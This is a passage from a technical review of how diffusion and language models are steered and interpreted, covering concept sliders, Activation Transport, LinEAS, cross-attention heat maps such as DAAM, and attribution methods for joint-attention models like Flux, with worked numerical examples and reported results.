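(W₀ + α · B · A) · h = W₀ · h + α · B · (A · h)

The slider therefore adds an input-dependent vector to the layer's output. For example, suppose the rank is 1, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) as a column, and α = 1.5. For h = (2, 1), A · h is 2 and the slider adds (0, 3). For h = (0, 1), A · h is 0 and the slider adds nothing. Ordinary steering would add the same vector in both cases. A slider can act strongly on some image positions and barely on others, and it does this in many layers at once.

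It is hard to tell how a slider works inside the model because the training loss compares only the predicted noise, so any weight change that produces the right output will do. An age slider might strengthen a representation of age that the model already had, or it might create the effect some other way. Gandikota and colleagues called their sliders interpretable in the sense that a person can tell what each one does to the images.

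Gandikota and colleagues found neurons in a GAN that control facial details such as the distance between the eyes, and trained sliders on images generated with them. The sliders worked, but this doesn't show that the diffusion model had a matching direction before training. They also trained a slider to repair hands. Raters found distorted hands in 62 per cent of 150 ordinary SDXL images and in 22 per cent of 150 images with the slider. Because a small weight change was enough to improve the hands, they took the result as a sign of a latent ability. It doesn't explain why the unmodified model draws hands badly. That would require finding out which inputs A responds to and what later layers do with the vectors that B adds.

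### Transporting activations

Researchers can also fit the intervention directly to activations. Ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount, which corrects their average but not their spread. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) found that the spread of activations in the language model Gemma2-2B differed between toxic and non-toxic sentences. Because of this difference, a constant shift can move some activations outside the range that later layers normally receive.

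Rodríguez and colleagues' method, Activation Transport, borrows from optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. When each value is a single number and movement is measured by squared distance, the best map preserves order, sending the smallest source value to the smallest target value, the median to the median, and so on. Storing this exact map for millions of activations would be impractical, so they approximate it with a separate straight line, T(a) = ωa + β, for each activation.

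To fit the line, sort the n source values aᵢ and the n target values bᵢ, pair them by rank, and minimise

Σ (bᵢ − ωaᵢ − β)²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ω · m_a, where m_a and m_b are the two means. Substituting this back leaves only the distances from the means, ãᵢ = aᵢ − m_a and b̃ᵢ = bᵢ − m_b. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero then gives

ω = Σ ãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σ ãᵢ²

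(The formula printed in the paper has Σ b̃ᵢ² in the denominator, which does not minimise the stated error.)

Suppose the source values are 2, 4 and 6 and the target values are 5, 6 and 7. The means are 4 and 6, and the deviations from them are (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). So ω = 4/8 = 0.5 and β = 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. The map sends 2, 4 and 6 to 5, 6 and 7. A mean shift would add 2 to each value and return 4, 6 and 8, and both 4 and 8 lie outside the target range.

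The strength λ mixes the old and new values:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ) · a + λ · (ωa + β)

With λ = 0.5, the value 6 becomes 6.5. Full strength is λ = 1, at which the activations should match the target distribution as closely as a line allows, whereas the multiplier on a steering vector has no natural maximum. With λ fixed, the map can also merge into a preceding linear layer, since a linear function of a linear function is linear. Activation steering then becomes a weight edit that adds no computation at run time.

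Rodríguez and colleagues estimate the maps one layer at a time, with the earlier maps already active, so that each new map accounts for their changes. When the aim is to remove something, they leave values outside the observed source range unchanged; in the example, a value of 9 would stay at 9. The method treats every activation as independent of the others, a simplification they acknowledge.

### The same method on text and images

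Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether steering reduces toxicity in language models, using 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. A classifier flagged 4.17 per cent of Gemma2-2B's continuations before steering and 0.56 per cent after it. For Llama3-8B, the share fell from 5.80 to 1.35 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 21.1 to 26.0 per cent for Gemma and from 25.5 to 33.2 per cent for Llama.

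For images they used a version of SDXL and the diffusion transformer FLUX.1 Schnell, both of which need only four denoising steps. They averaged activations over image positions to fit the maps, then applied the maps at each position. The source data were 2,048 ordinary image captions, and the target data were the same captions with style tags, such as "cyberpunk, neon lights". On 512 new captions, a CLIP classifier found the target style in about 12 per cent of SDXL's images before steering and about 95 per cent at full strength. The steered images kept about 80 per cent of the original similarity to the caption.

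The main comparison was with ITI-C, a language-model method that adds a direction from a linear classifier. The table gives the strength at which each method worked best.

| Task | Model | Activation Transport | ITI-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing toxicity | Gemma2-2B | 1 | 8 |
| Reducing toxicity | Llama3-8B | 1 | 3 |
| Inducing a concept in text | Gemma2-2B | about 1 | about 5 |
| Increasing truthfulness | Both language models | 1 | 2 |
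| Inducing a style | SDXL | 1 | 2 |
| Inducing a style | Flux | 1 | 1 |
| Removing an object | SDXL | 1 | 4 |
| Removing an object | Flux | 1 | 5 |

A steering strength that works for both text and images without retuning is good evidence that the method transfers, and better evidence than the individual scores, which come from different measures. But the transfer was uneven. The object-removal test used prompts such as "without a pink elephant", which often make image models draw the elephant. Activation Transport generally removed the object with less damage to the picture than ITI-C did. On Flux, however, it failed to remove a white bear in several examples where ITI-C succeeded, and its sketch and watercolour effects were sometimes weak. Steering the Flux blocks nearest the output degraded the images, so Rodríguez and colleagues did not steer those blocks. Another language-model method,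 AURA, which dampens selected neurons, produced only noisy images.

Matching the spread of activations as well as their mean also seems to matter more for images than for text. On text, a plain mean shift reduced toxicity as well as the full map did, to 0.54 per cent on Gemma and 1.38 per cent on Llama. On SDXL, the mean shift failed to produce some styles, such as art nouveau, in pictures where the full map succeeded. This contrast rests on a few examples.

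### Fitting all layers together

Fitting maps one layer at a time can't account for how each map affects later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein et al., 2025) introduces LinEAS, which trains all the maps together. For each activation, LinEAS sorts the steered source values and the target values and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. The loss is the sum of these averages over all activations and layers. In the earlier example, the loss is (9 + 4 + 1)/3 = 4.67 without steering, 0.67 after the mean shift and 0 after the fitted line. An optional penalty pushes most maps towards ω = 1 and β = 0, which leaves their activations unchanged.

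The gain is clearest with little data. With 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced Gemma2-2B's toxicity from 4.0 to 0.7 per cent, while the layer-by-layer method reduced it to 1.6 per cent. On DeepSeek-7B, the two methods performed about the same, at 2.3 and 2.2 per cent. LinEAS took 564 seconds to train, compared with 16 for the layer-by-layer method. In a truthfulness test with 32 examples, the layer-by-layer method lowered the accuracy of the language model Qwen-7B from 37.8 to 32.2 per cent, while LinEAS raised it to 40.1 per cent. With 1,024 examples, the layer-by-layer method did better, reaching 42.6 per cent compared with 39.6 for LinEAS. On Qwen-7B, the penalty could also limit the intervention to about 1 per cent of the activations without weakening the reduction in toxicity.

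Unlike the stacked sliders, LinEAS has been measured on how well it combines concepts, though only in text. Rodríguez and colleagues trained separate maps for five concepts, such as fishing and elephants, and applied them in pairs. Both concepts appeared in 19 per cent of the generated sentences, against 1.3 per cent for the older method and 17 per cent when they used only a prompt asking for both.

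Both methods steer every input, including those that need no correction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a learned strength that can vary with the input. Ordinary training set this strength close to 1 everywhere, which reproduced LinEAS, so the method also needs a penalty for changing the original activations.

The image test of LinEAS was narrower than the text tests. Its CLIP score for matching the requested style was 0.30, against 0.29 for the older method. The visible difference was larger. Ten participants compared LinEAS with the older method and ITI-C on 100 combinations of prompt and style, and chose the LinEAS image 63 per cent of the time. The image model, DMD2, ran with a single denoising step, so a steered image never returned to the network as input. The experiment therefore didn't test how the maps behave when their effects accumulate over many steps.

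## What do cross-attention maps show in a U-Net?

In a text-to-image U-Net, cross-attention links parts of the image to words in the prompt. For each image position, the network computes a weight for every token in the prompt. Plotting one token's weights over all positions gives a heat map, and the map for "dog" usually highlights the dog. Many researchers have read such maps as explanations of what each word does.

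### How the weights work

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, write the operation as

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = MV

The layer computes Q from the noisy image's activations, with one query vector per image position. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into one vector per token. The layer uses these vectors to compute K and V, which hold one key vector and one value vector per token. The constant d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Softmax turns the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to 1.

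Take the prompt "a red ball", d = 4, and one image position with the query (2, 2, 0, 0). The keys and values here are invented:

| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| red | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| ball | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |

The output is the sum of the last column, (0.76, 1.07). A heat map would show only the weights, and "ball" has by far the largest. But "red" contributes more to the output, because its value vector is longer.

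The weights are also relative, so if the prompt gains a word that better fits a position in the image, the weight of "ball" there falls even though nothing about the ball has changed. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) observed in *Attend-and-Excite* that much of the weight in Stable Diffusion always goes to the start-of-text token.

### One heat map per word

A U-Net produces a great many of these maps, since each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and the network repeats all of them at every denoising step. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined them into a single map per word for Stable Diffusion 2.0. They had ruled out two standard attribution methods. Gradients would have required a backward pass for every pixel at every step, and small changes to the input led to very different images. Their method, DAAM, works as follows:

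1. Generate an image and store every cross-attention weight.
2. Enlarge each grid of weights to the size of the image, with smooth interpolation between grid points. In an image 512 pixels wide, one cell of a 16 × 16 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels.
3. For word k, add up the enlarged grids M̃ over all heads, layers and steps: D_k(x, y) = Σ M̃_k(x, y).
4. To get a sharp outline, keep the pixels where D_k is at least a fraction τ of its maximum.

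To test the maps, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from captions in COCO, a standard photo dataset, and 100 more from captions with randomly swapped nouns. They outlined by hand every object that a noun in the prompt referred to, then compared the outlines with the maps using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The scores below are percentages, and DAAM's use τ = 0.4.

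| Method | COCO captions, 80 categories | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 categories | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO (no labelled training data) | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg (labelled data, takes text) | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Mask2Former (labelled data, 80 categories) | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |

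This is a good result for a by-product of image generation, although DAAM received the nouns from the prompt and STEGO did not. It shows that the map for a noun tends to lie on the right object, but not that the attention weights put the object there. A region's queries may match the key for "dog" because the region has already started to look like a dog.

Other parts of speech have no outlines to compare with, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps from 1 to 5. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored around 4, and maps for numerals and adverbs closer to 3. Tang and colleagues claim only that these maps are plausible, and concede that the map for "quickly" might fit "running" equally well.

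### How words bind to regions

Tang and colleagues then compared the maps of different words in 1,000 prompts. Even unrelated words overlapped with an IoU of 47.5, so overlap alone is weak evidence of a connection. The differences between kinds of word pair are more informative. On average, a verb's map covered 76 per cent of its object's map, while the object's map covered only 46 per cent of the verb's. Adjectives' maps also spread beyond those of their nouns, covering 78 per cent of the noun's map, while the noun's map covered 62 per cent of the adjective's.

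The cross-attention maps for adjectives can spread beyond the objects they describe, and so can the adjectives' effects on the image. With the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" extended over much of the image and the shed wasn't clean. When Tang and colleagues held all the cross-attention maps fixed and changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden", the shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. This causal test used only a handful of prompts, but it supports the idea that the broad map shows where the adjective affects the image.

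Tang and colleagues also examined prompts that name two objects, such as "a giraffe and a zebra". Stable Diffusion drew both objects in 52 per cent of images when they belonged to the same category and in 61 per cent when they did not. The IoU of the two words' maps was 46.7 for objects in the same category and 22.9 for the others. Accuracy was above 70 per cent where the maps overlapped little and at most 36 per cent where they overlapped heavily. Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to entangled features. The overlap may also be a result of the failure, because if only a giraffe appears, both words' maps can match only the giraffe.

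### Changing the maps

Prompt-to-Prompt, which served as a baseline for concept sliders, intervenes on the maps directly. Hertz and colleagues run Imagen, a U-Net model from Google, on the original and edited prompts from the same starting noise. At each step they replace the edited prompt's M with the original's but keep the edited prompt's V, so the new words supply the content and the original maps determine where it goes.

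"Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control" edits an image by generating it again with a changed prompt and replacing the new cross-attention maps with those from the original generation. Changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" this way left the layout intact, while reusing only the same noise gave the cake a completely different shape. When "bicycle" was changed to "car" and the maps were replaced at every step, the picture still showed a bicycle, so the method usually stops replacing them partway through. To add a phrase, it copies the maps only for the words that both prompts share. It can also multiply a single word's map by a factor between −2 and 2, for example to vary the snow on a "snowy mountain".

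All of this evidence consists of example pictures, but they are hard to explain unless the maps influence layout. A narrower claim is that a word's heat map marks the region the word controls. The experiments that scale a single word's map come closest to testing this, but they scale the whole map at once rather than one region at a time.

Attend-and-Excite addresses prompts such as "a cat and a frog" for which Stable Diffusion leaves out one of the subjects. Chefer and colleagues average the 16 × 16 maps, discard the start marker, renormalise the weights, and smooth the map A_s for each subject s. The loss depends on the most neglected subject:

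L = max over s of (1 − max A_s)

z′ = z − α · ∇L

Attend-and-Excite gives each subject in the prompt a loss, equal to one minus the highest weight in its cross-attention map, and updates the noisy image z to reduce the largest loss. If the highest weight is 0.7 for "lion" and 0.2 for "crown", the losses are 0.3 and 0.8, so the update increases the weight for "crown". The method applies this update during the first 25 of 50 denoising steps. At three of these steps, it repeats the update until every subject's highest weight reaches a minimum, which rises from 0.05 at the first of the three to 0.8 at the last.

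In a study where 65 participants chose between four methods, Attend-and-Excite received 91 per cent of the votes for prompts with two animals, and unmodified Stable Diffusion received 2 per cent. Attend-and-Excite received 77 to 78 per cent for the other two types of prompt. This is strong evidence that the method works, but less direct evidence about the maps, because the update changes the noisy image and therefore everything the network computes from it, not just the attention weights. Chefer and colleagues smooth the maps because they also found that a single position could have a high weight when the image contained only a silhouette resembling part of the animal.

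Chefer and colleagues' work also shows that the maps can be misleading as explanations. When the frog was missing from the image, its map still highlighted unrelated areas. Softmax gives every token some weight, so a word always has a map, whether or not it had any visible effect. They argue that the maps become faithful once their method has restored the missing subject. The restored maps do lie on the right objects, but the method had optimised the attention weights that the maps display.

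### What a token stands for

A heat map labelled "pool" shows the weight on the token "pool", but the text encoder has already mixed that token with the rest of the prompt. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (*Follow the Flow*, 2025) measured what individual tokens contain after encoding. They encoded a full prompt, replaced every token vector except one with the vectors of empty padding, and generated an image from the result. A vision-language model then judged what the image showed.

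Their main results come from FLUX.1 Schnell, whose text encoder is separate from the image network. For 89 per cent of words and phrases, at least one token was enough on its own to produce the object, and usually only one or two tokens were. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. Removing the tokens that did not work alone left 99 per cent of the correct images correct. High attention on such a token would therefore be a poor guide to what shaped the image.

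In 11 per cent of word pairs, one item's token carried information about the other. In "a pool by a table", the token "pool" alone produced a pool table, so its heat map would show where the pool table is. Kaplan and colleagues also collected 110 prompts in which the model misread an unambiguous word, such as "bats" near a baseball stadium. In 93 per cent of them, the error was already present in the word's encoding. Replacing that encoding with one made from only the word and its modifiers reduced misreadings on FLUX.1 Schnell from 94 to 14 per cent. A baseline that confined each item's attention to its own box reduced them only to 43 per cent, so for these errors the content of the tokens mattered more than where attention went.

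Text encoders differ in how they spread a prompt's meaning across its tokens. In SDXL-Turbo, a U-Net model that encodes text with CLIP, Kaplan and colleagues found that one summary token held most of the meaning and the others held little. This is a serious problem for word-level attention maps in the Stable Diffusion family, where CLIP encoders are common.

In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to identify the colour in prompts such as "an orange car" from the cross-attention map of a single word in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Averaged over five of the ten colours, accuracy was 43 per cent for the map of "car" and 10 per cent, about chance, for that of "a". Both maps use the same queries, so the difference probably comes from the keys. CLIP's encoder passes information only from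 left to right, so information about the colour can reach "car" but not the article before it.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the cross-attention maps in all layers during editing, a dog did not fully turn into a rabbit and a black car stayed black. When they instead replaced only the self-attention maps, which relate image positions to one another, in layers 4 to 14, the edit worked and the layout was preserved. On a CLIP measure of whether the image changed in the same direction as the text, this method scored 0.266 on generated cars, against 0.245 for Prompt-to-Prompt. On photographs from ImageNet, the scores were almost equal, at 0.247 and 0.243. Hertz and colleagues found that cross-attention maps can control layout, but an editing method can preserve layout without replacing them.

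### What an average hides

DAAM adds up the attention maps from all heads, treating the heads as interchangeable. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, tested this assumption on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads. To sort the heads, they used a method from their earlier *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024). While the model generates random images, the method feeds each head words for 34 concepts, such as animals, and counts how often each concept gets the most attention from that head.

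On 100 images of animals, maps from the 30 heads most relevant to animals reached an IoU of 0.777, against 0.754 for DAAM and 0.617 for the 30 least relevant heads. The heads clearly differ, but the gain over DAAM is small and fragile. With 20 or 40 heads at the same threshold, the score was below DAAM's, and Park, Ko and colleagues chose the number 30 using the same 100 images. A more interesting result comes from a single prompt, "a mouse and other office objects", for which the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The animal heads highlighted the animal and the electronics heads highlighted the computer mouse, while DAAM's map covered both.

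Even a map from the right heads omits the value vectors, as in the red ball example, and the effects of later layers. Self-attention can carry information between positions, so a word may change regions where its own weight is low. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) cites work on language models showing that attention is often a poor guide to what drives a prediction, and that researchers can manipulate attention weights without changing the prediction. In a U-Net, too, a word's attention weight is not a reliable measure of its effect on the image.

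### Checks against interventions, and current use

Few studies compare the maps with the results of an independent intervention. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) switches SDXL to a prompt with a new concept at different steps and records how often the concept appears in the image. When the switch succeeded more often, DAAM-style maps for the concept were usually clearer and more concentrated. The paper makes this comparison only by eye and does not measure agreement. The pattern may also reflect only whether the object appeared, since a map has no object region to concentrate on when the object is absent. A stricter test would remove one word's weight from one region, measure the change there, and compare it with the map's value, across many words. None of the experiments above does this.

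The maps are still widely used. The survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) lists attention-map control among the most effective techniques for detailed image generation. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites DAAM for word-level attribution and adds a tool for comparing maps step by step, including how pairs of words compete for the same area.

*BiasMap* (2025) looks for social biases using OVAM, an extension that draws maps for words outside the prompt. OVAM combines the queries from the image's generation with keys from another text, so a researcher could generate "a doctor" and then map "woman" onto the result. Because "woman" played no part in generating that image, its map can show only which regions resemble the word's key, not any effect of the word. Ordinary maps show the same kind of match, and only an intervention can determine whether the word also shaped the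 region. Newer models such as Flux use joint attention, so they don't have separate cross-attention layers to read.

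## Can attribution maps be recovered when text and image share one attention?

DAAM and similar methods make heat maps from the weights of a U-Net's cross-attention layers. Flux, Stable Diffusion 3 and other recent image models use joint attention instead, so these methods no longer apply directly. The weights between image regions and words still exist, but as part of a larger matrix.

### One matrix with four blocks

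Joint attention stacks the queries, keys and values of the image tokens on top of those of the text tokens:

Q = [Q_image; Q_text], K = [K_image; K_text], V = [V_image; V_text]

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = AV

Each row of A belongs to one token and shows how strongly it attends to every token in the sequence. For an image of four patches and the prompt "a red ball", A has seven rows and seven columns:

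| Query ↓ / Key → | patch 1 | patch 2 | patch 3 | patch 4 | a | red | ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patch 1 | II | II | II | II | **IT** | **IT** | **IT** |
| patch 2 | II | II | II | II | **IT** | **IT** | **IT** |
| patch 3 | II | II | II | II | **IT** | **IT** | **IT** |
| patch 4 | II | II | II | II | **IT** | **IT** | **IT** |
| a | TI | TI | TI | TI | TT | TT | TT |
| red | TI | TI | TI | TI | TT | TT | TT |
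| ball | TI | TI | TI | TI | TT | TT | TT |

The image-to-image block (II) corresponds to a U-Net's self-attention. The image-to-text block (IT, in bold) corresponds to cross-attention, because it passes information from the words to the image patches. The other two blocks have no counterpart in a U-Net's attention layers. The text-to-image block (TI) passes information from the image to the words, and the text-to-text block (TT) passes information between words.

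Real attention matrices are much larger. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, Flux has 1,024 image tokens and 512 text positions (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *What Concepts Lie Within?*). FLUX.1-dev has 57 blocks with 24 attention heads each. In the first 19, the double-stream blocks, image and text tokens have separate weights and residual streams and interact only through attention. In the other 38, the single-stream blocks, the same weights process both.

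*Seg4Diff* (2025) measures how Stable Diffusion 3 distributes attention over the four blocks, using images from 50 varied prompts. The image-to-text block is about one fortieth the size of the image-to-image block but gets far more attention than its size would suggest. Text tokens attend mostly to other text tokens.

### Why the U-Net recipe fails

In a U-Net, the text encoder produces the prompt's token vectors, which stay the same in every layer. With joint attention, every layer updates them with information from the other words and from the image. In deep layers, the vector for "ball" may contain information about the grass around the ball. A heat map labelled "ball" then no longer shows how the image attends to a fixed representation of the word.

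Image and text also compete in one softmax. In the earlier cross-attention example, a patch had scores of 0, 1 and 2 for "a", "red" and "ball". Joint attention adds four more scores, one for each patch, and the weights then depend on those as well:

| Scores for the four patches | a | red | ball | All patches together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (cross-attention) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | – |
| all 0 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
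| all 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

The weight of "ball" falls from 0.49 to 0.18 although the text hasn't changed. Dividing the three text weights by their sum restores the first row but discards how much the patch attends to the prompt as a whole. Padding complicates this further, since a short prompt leaves most of Flux's 512 text positions empty and they still get attention. *Seg4Diff* shows that when Stable Diffusion 3 generates without a prompt, the padding tokens' maps divide the image into meaningful regions.

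Finally, the attention matrix has no column for a word that isn't in the prompt. In a U-Net, OVAM can still compute a map for such a word after the image is generated. With joint attention, the key for "grass" at the tenth layer depends on how the nine earlier layers updated that token, so the word has to be in the sequence from the start, but adding it to the prompt would change the image.

### Concept tokens that don't affect the image

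Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solve the problem of the missing column by running extra tokens alongside the prompt. The method needs no training and works as follows:

1. Choose a list of one-token concepts, such as "ball", "grass" and "sky", and encode them with T5, the text encoder that Flux uses for the prompt.
2. At each double-stream layer, compute a query, a key and a value for every concept, using the weights that the layer applies to prompt tokens.
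3. Let the concepts attend to the image tokens and to one another: o_c = softmax(q_c · [k_image; k_concept]ᵀ) · [v_image; v_concept]
4. Run the model's ordinary joint attention over the image and the prompt, leaving the concepts out. This gives an output vector o_x for every image patch.
5. Update each concept's own residual stream with o_c, using the layer's existing weights for text, and go on to the next layer.
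6. Compare the outputs of patches and concepts by their dot products: map = softmax(o_x · o_cᵀ)
7. Average the maps over layers.

The image tokens never attend to the concept tokens, so adding them does not change the image. The concept tokens pass through every layer and take in information from the image, as the prompt tokens do, but they do not attend directly to the prompt.

The other new idea is to use attention outputs in step 6. An attention output is the sum of everything the token received, so it includes the value vectors, which heat maps of attention weights leave out. Suppose the output vectors are (2, 0) for "ball" and (0, 2) for "grass", and a patch has the output (1.5, 0.2). The patch's dot products with them are 3.0 and 0.4, which the softmax turns into 0.93 for "ball" and 0.07 for "grass".

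The softmax runs over the concepts at each patch, so each concept's map depends on which other concepts are on the list. If the researcher adds "sphere" with the output (1.8, 0.1), its dot product is 2.72. The value for "ball" then drops from 0.93 to 0.55, even if the other vectors stay the same. With only one concept on the list, the map would be 1 everywhere.

### Results on photographs

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. They took real photographs, added noise up to level 500 of 1,000, and passed them through FLUX.1 Schnell. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 images, most with one central object. They also used two sets of images from Pascal VOC, another standard dataset, one with 930 images that each contain a single class of object and one with 1,449 images that may contain several. They knew the class in each image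 in advance and used its name, along with some fixed background words, as the concept list.

They compared the maps with DAAM's U-Net maps and with methods for the image-recognition models CLIP and DINO. DINO learns from images alone. The table gives the mean IoU in per cent for some of the methods.

| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
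| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 Schnell | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Raw attention scores | FLUX.1 Schnell | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | – |
| DINO attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| TransInterp | CLIP | 62.0 | 57.1 | – |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |

ConceptAttention leads DINO by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-Segmentation. DINO's attention map takes no text and highlights the main object, which is nearly enough when each photograph has one main object. Images with several classes are the harder test because a method has to tell the objects apart, and on these ConceptAttention leads TextSpan by 13 points and the raw scores by 24.

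The comparison with DAAM changes the model as well as the method, since DAAM runs on SDXL, which is older than Flux. The raw Flux scores are a cleaner baseline, but they come from concept queries and image keys, which correspond to the text-to-image block, whereas DAAM's maps correspond to the image-to-text block. The table therefore doesn't show how well the closest counterpart of a cross-attention map would do in Flux. *Seg4Diff* uses the image-to-text block for segmentation in Stable Diffusion 3 and gets high-quality masks by averaging its weights over the heads of one well-chosen layer. Raw attention may therefore work better than the table suggests.

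The conference version by Helbling and colleagues extends the comparison on ImageNet-Segmentation to 15 other methods, all of which score lower, and also applies the maps to video models.

### Which parts of the method matter

Helbling and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time on ImageNet-Segmentation. Comparing patches and concepts by their outputs, rather than by queries and keys or by values, made a large difference to mean IoU:

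| Vectors compared | Without softmax over concepts | With softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Values | 29.8 | 29.7 |
| Outputs | 65.0 | 71.0 |

The score also depends on what the concepts attend to in step 3. It was 35.7 when they attended to neither the image nor one another, 34.9 when they attended only to one another, 62.0 when they attended only to the image, and 71.0 when they attended to both. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attention among the concepts pushes their vectors apart, so that two concepts don't mark the same region, but they didn't test this directly.

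Deeper layers gave better maps than early ones, and combining all layers beat any single layer. The main results are averaged over the last ten double-stream layers. Maps were best at a middle noise level, even though a cleaner image contains more information about where the object is. This is probably because the model only has to work out what an image shows when noise hides part of it.

### Reusing the maps for other tasks

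*MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) uses concept tokens as one part of a system that generates an image together with a segmentation, a depth map or a map of the most prominent object. It leaves the 12 billion parameters of FLUX.1-dev unchanged and trains small decoders, about 36 million parameters in total, on the model's activations. The concepts depend on the task, for example "near" and "far" for depth.

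The decoders take activations from four single-stream blocks and four noise levels. For segmentation on Pascal VOC, the mean IoU rose as Akarken and colleagues added components:

| Input to the decoder | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Activations from one nearly clean step | 50.2 |
| The same, with raw attention maps averaged over all prompt tokens | 58.3 |
| The same, with concept maps instead | 63.8 |
| Concept maps and activations from four steps | 78.9 |

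Concept maps at a single step account for 13.6 points of the 28.7-point gain that Akarken and colleagues credit entirely to combining several steps, which leaves 15.1 points for the extra steps. The single step was also a weak starting point because it was close to the clean image, where Helbling and colleagues had found the maps to be worse than at middle noise levels. Concept maps improved predictions of the prominent object, whereas raw attention maps made them worse than using no maps.

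A trained decoder is more powerful than a linear probe but has the same limit. It shows that Flux's activations contain the outlines and depth of a scene, spread over the denoising steps, but not that Flux uses this information to generate the image.

### Locating an object and explaining it

The evidence supports the claim that Helbling and colleagues' maps show where the model represents a concept, which is narrower than their claim that the maps give insight into the model's inner workings. Concept tokens don't affect the image, so their maps can't show a concept's effect on it. A high value means that a patch and a concept have similar output vectors. The maps can be used, for instance, to check halfway through denoising whether and where a dog is taking shape, but not to find out why the dog appears or which word caused it.

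The segmentation benchmarks don't test this either, because they use existing photographs and Flux only processed noisy copies of them. DINO can't generate images but still comes close on ImageNet-Segmentation, so a high score there is weak evidence about generation.

Showing what attention causes requires changing it while the model generates. *Seg4Diff* does this for whole layers. It first measures the length of the value vectors in each block of Stable Diffusion 3, since a token's contribution depends on this length as well as on its attention weight. In a few blocks, most clearly the ninth, the text tokens have much longer value vectors than the image tokens. Blurring the image-to-text weights in these blocks, which spreads each word's influence over neighbouring patches, produced images that no longer matched the prompt. Blurring the weights in other blocks changed little.

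*Seg4Diff* also turns the blur into a form of guidance. At each step the model makes a second prediction with blurred weights, and the sampler moves away from it:

ε̃ = ε̂ + s · (ε̂ − ε̂_blurred)

This noticeably improved the pictures. Both results are example images, but together they are good evidence that a few layers do most of the matching between image and text.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked at single attention heads. For a word in the prompt, they define the sensitivity of head k as

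S_k = average of A_k[i, word] over the 5 per cent of patches i with the highest weights

The average includes so few patches because an object usually covers only part of the image. Across 1,500 prompts about 100 kinds of object, the most sensitive 5 per cent of heads, about 68 of the 1,368 in FLUX.1-dev, accounted for 78.2 per cent of total sensitivity. For the word "nude", the sensitive heads were mostly in blocks 6 to 27.

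Heads in U-Nets also differ in the concepts they respond to, but here the researchers intervened on the heads. When they set the weights for "nude" to zero in the most sensitive 5 per cent of heads, the nudity disappeared from the image. When they did the same in the least sensitive 99 per cent, it remained, so the other 1 per cent, about 14 heads, were enough to produce it. This is the most direct evidence so far that particular heads carry a word's content into a Flux image, but it rests on pictures for a single concept.

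A nearest-neighbour classifier given the list of all 1,368 sensitivities for one word picked the right one of 100 objects 98.7 per cent of the time. However, the prompts for a class presumably name it with the same word, and different words have different keys, so the classifier may be recognising words rather than anything about the image.

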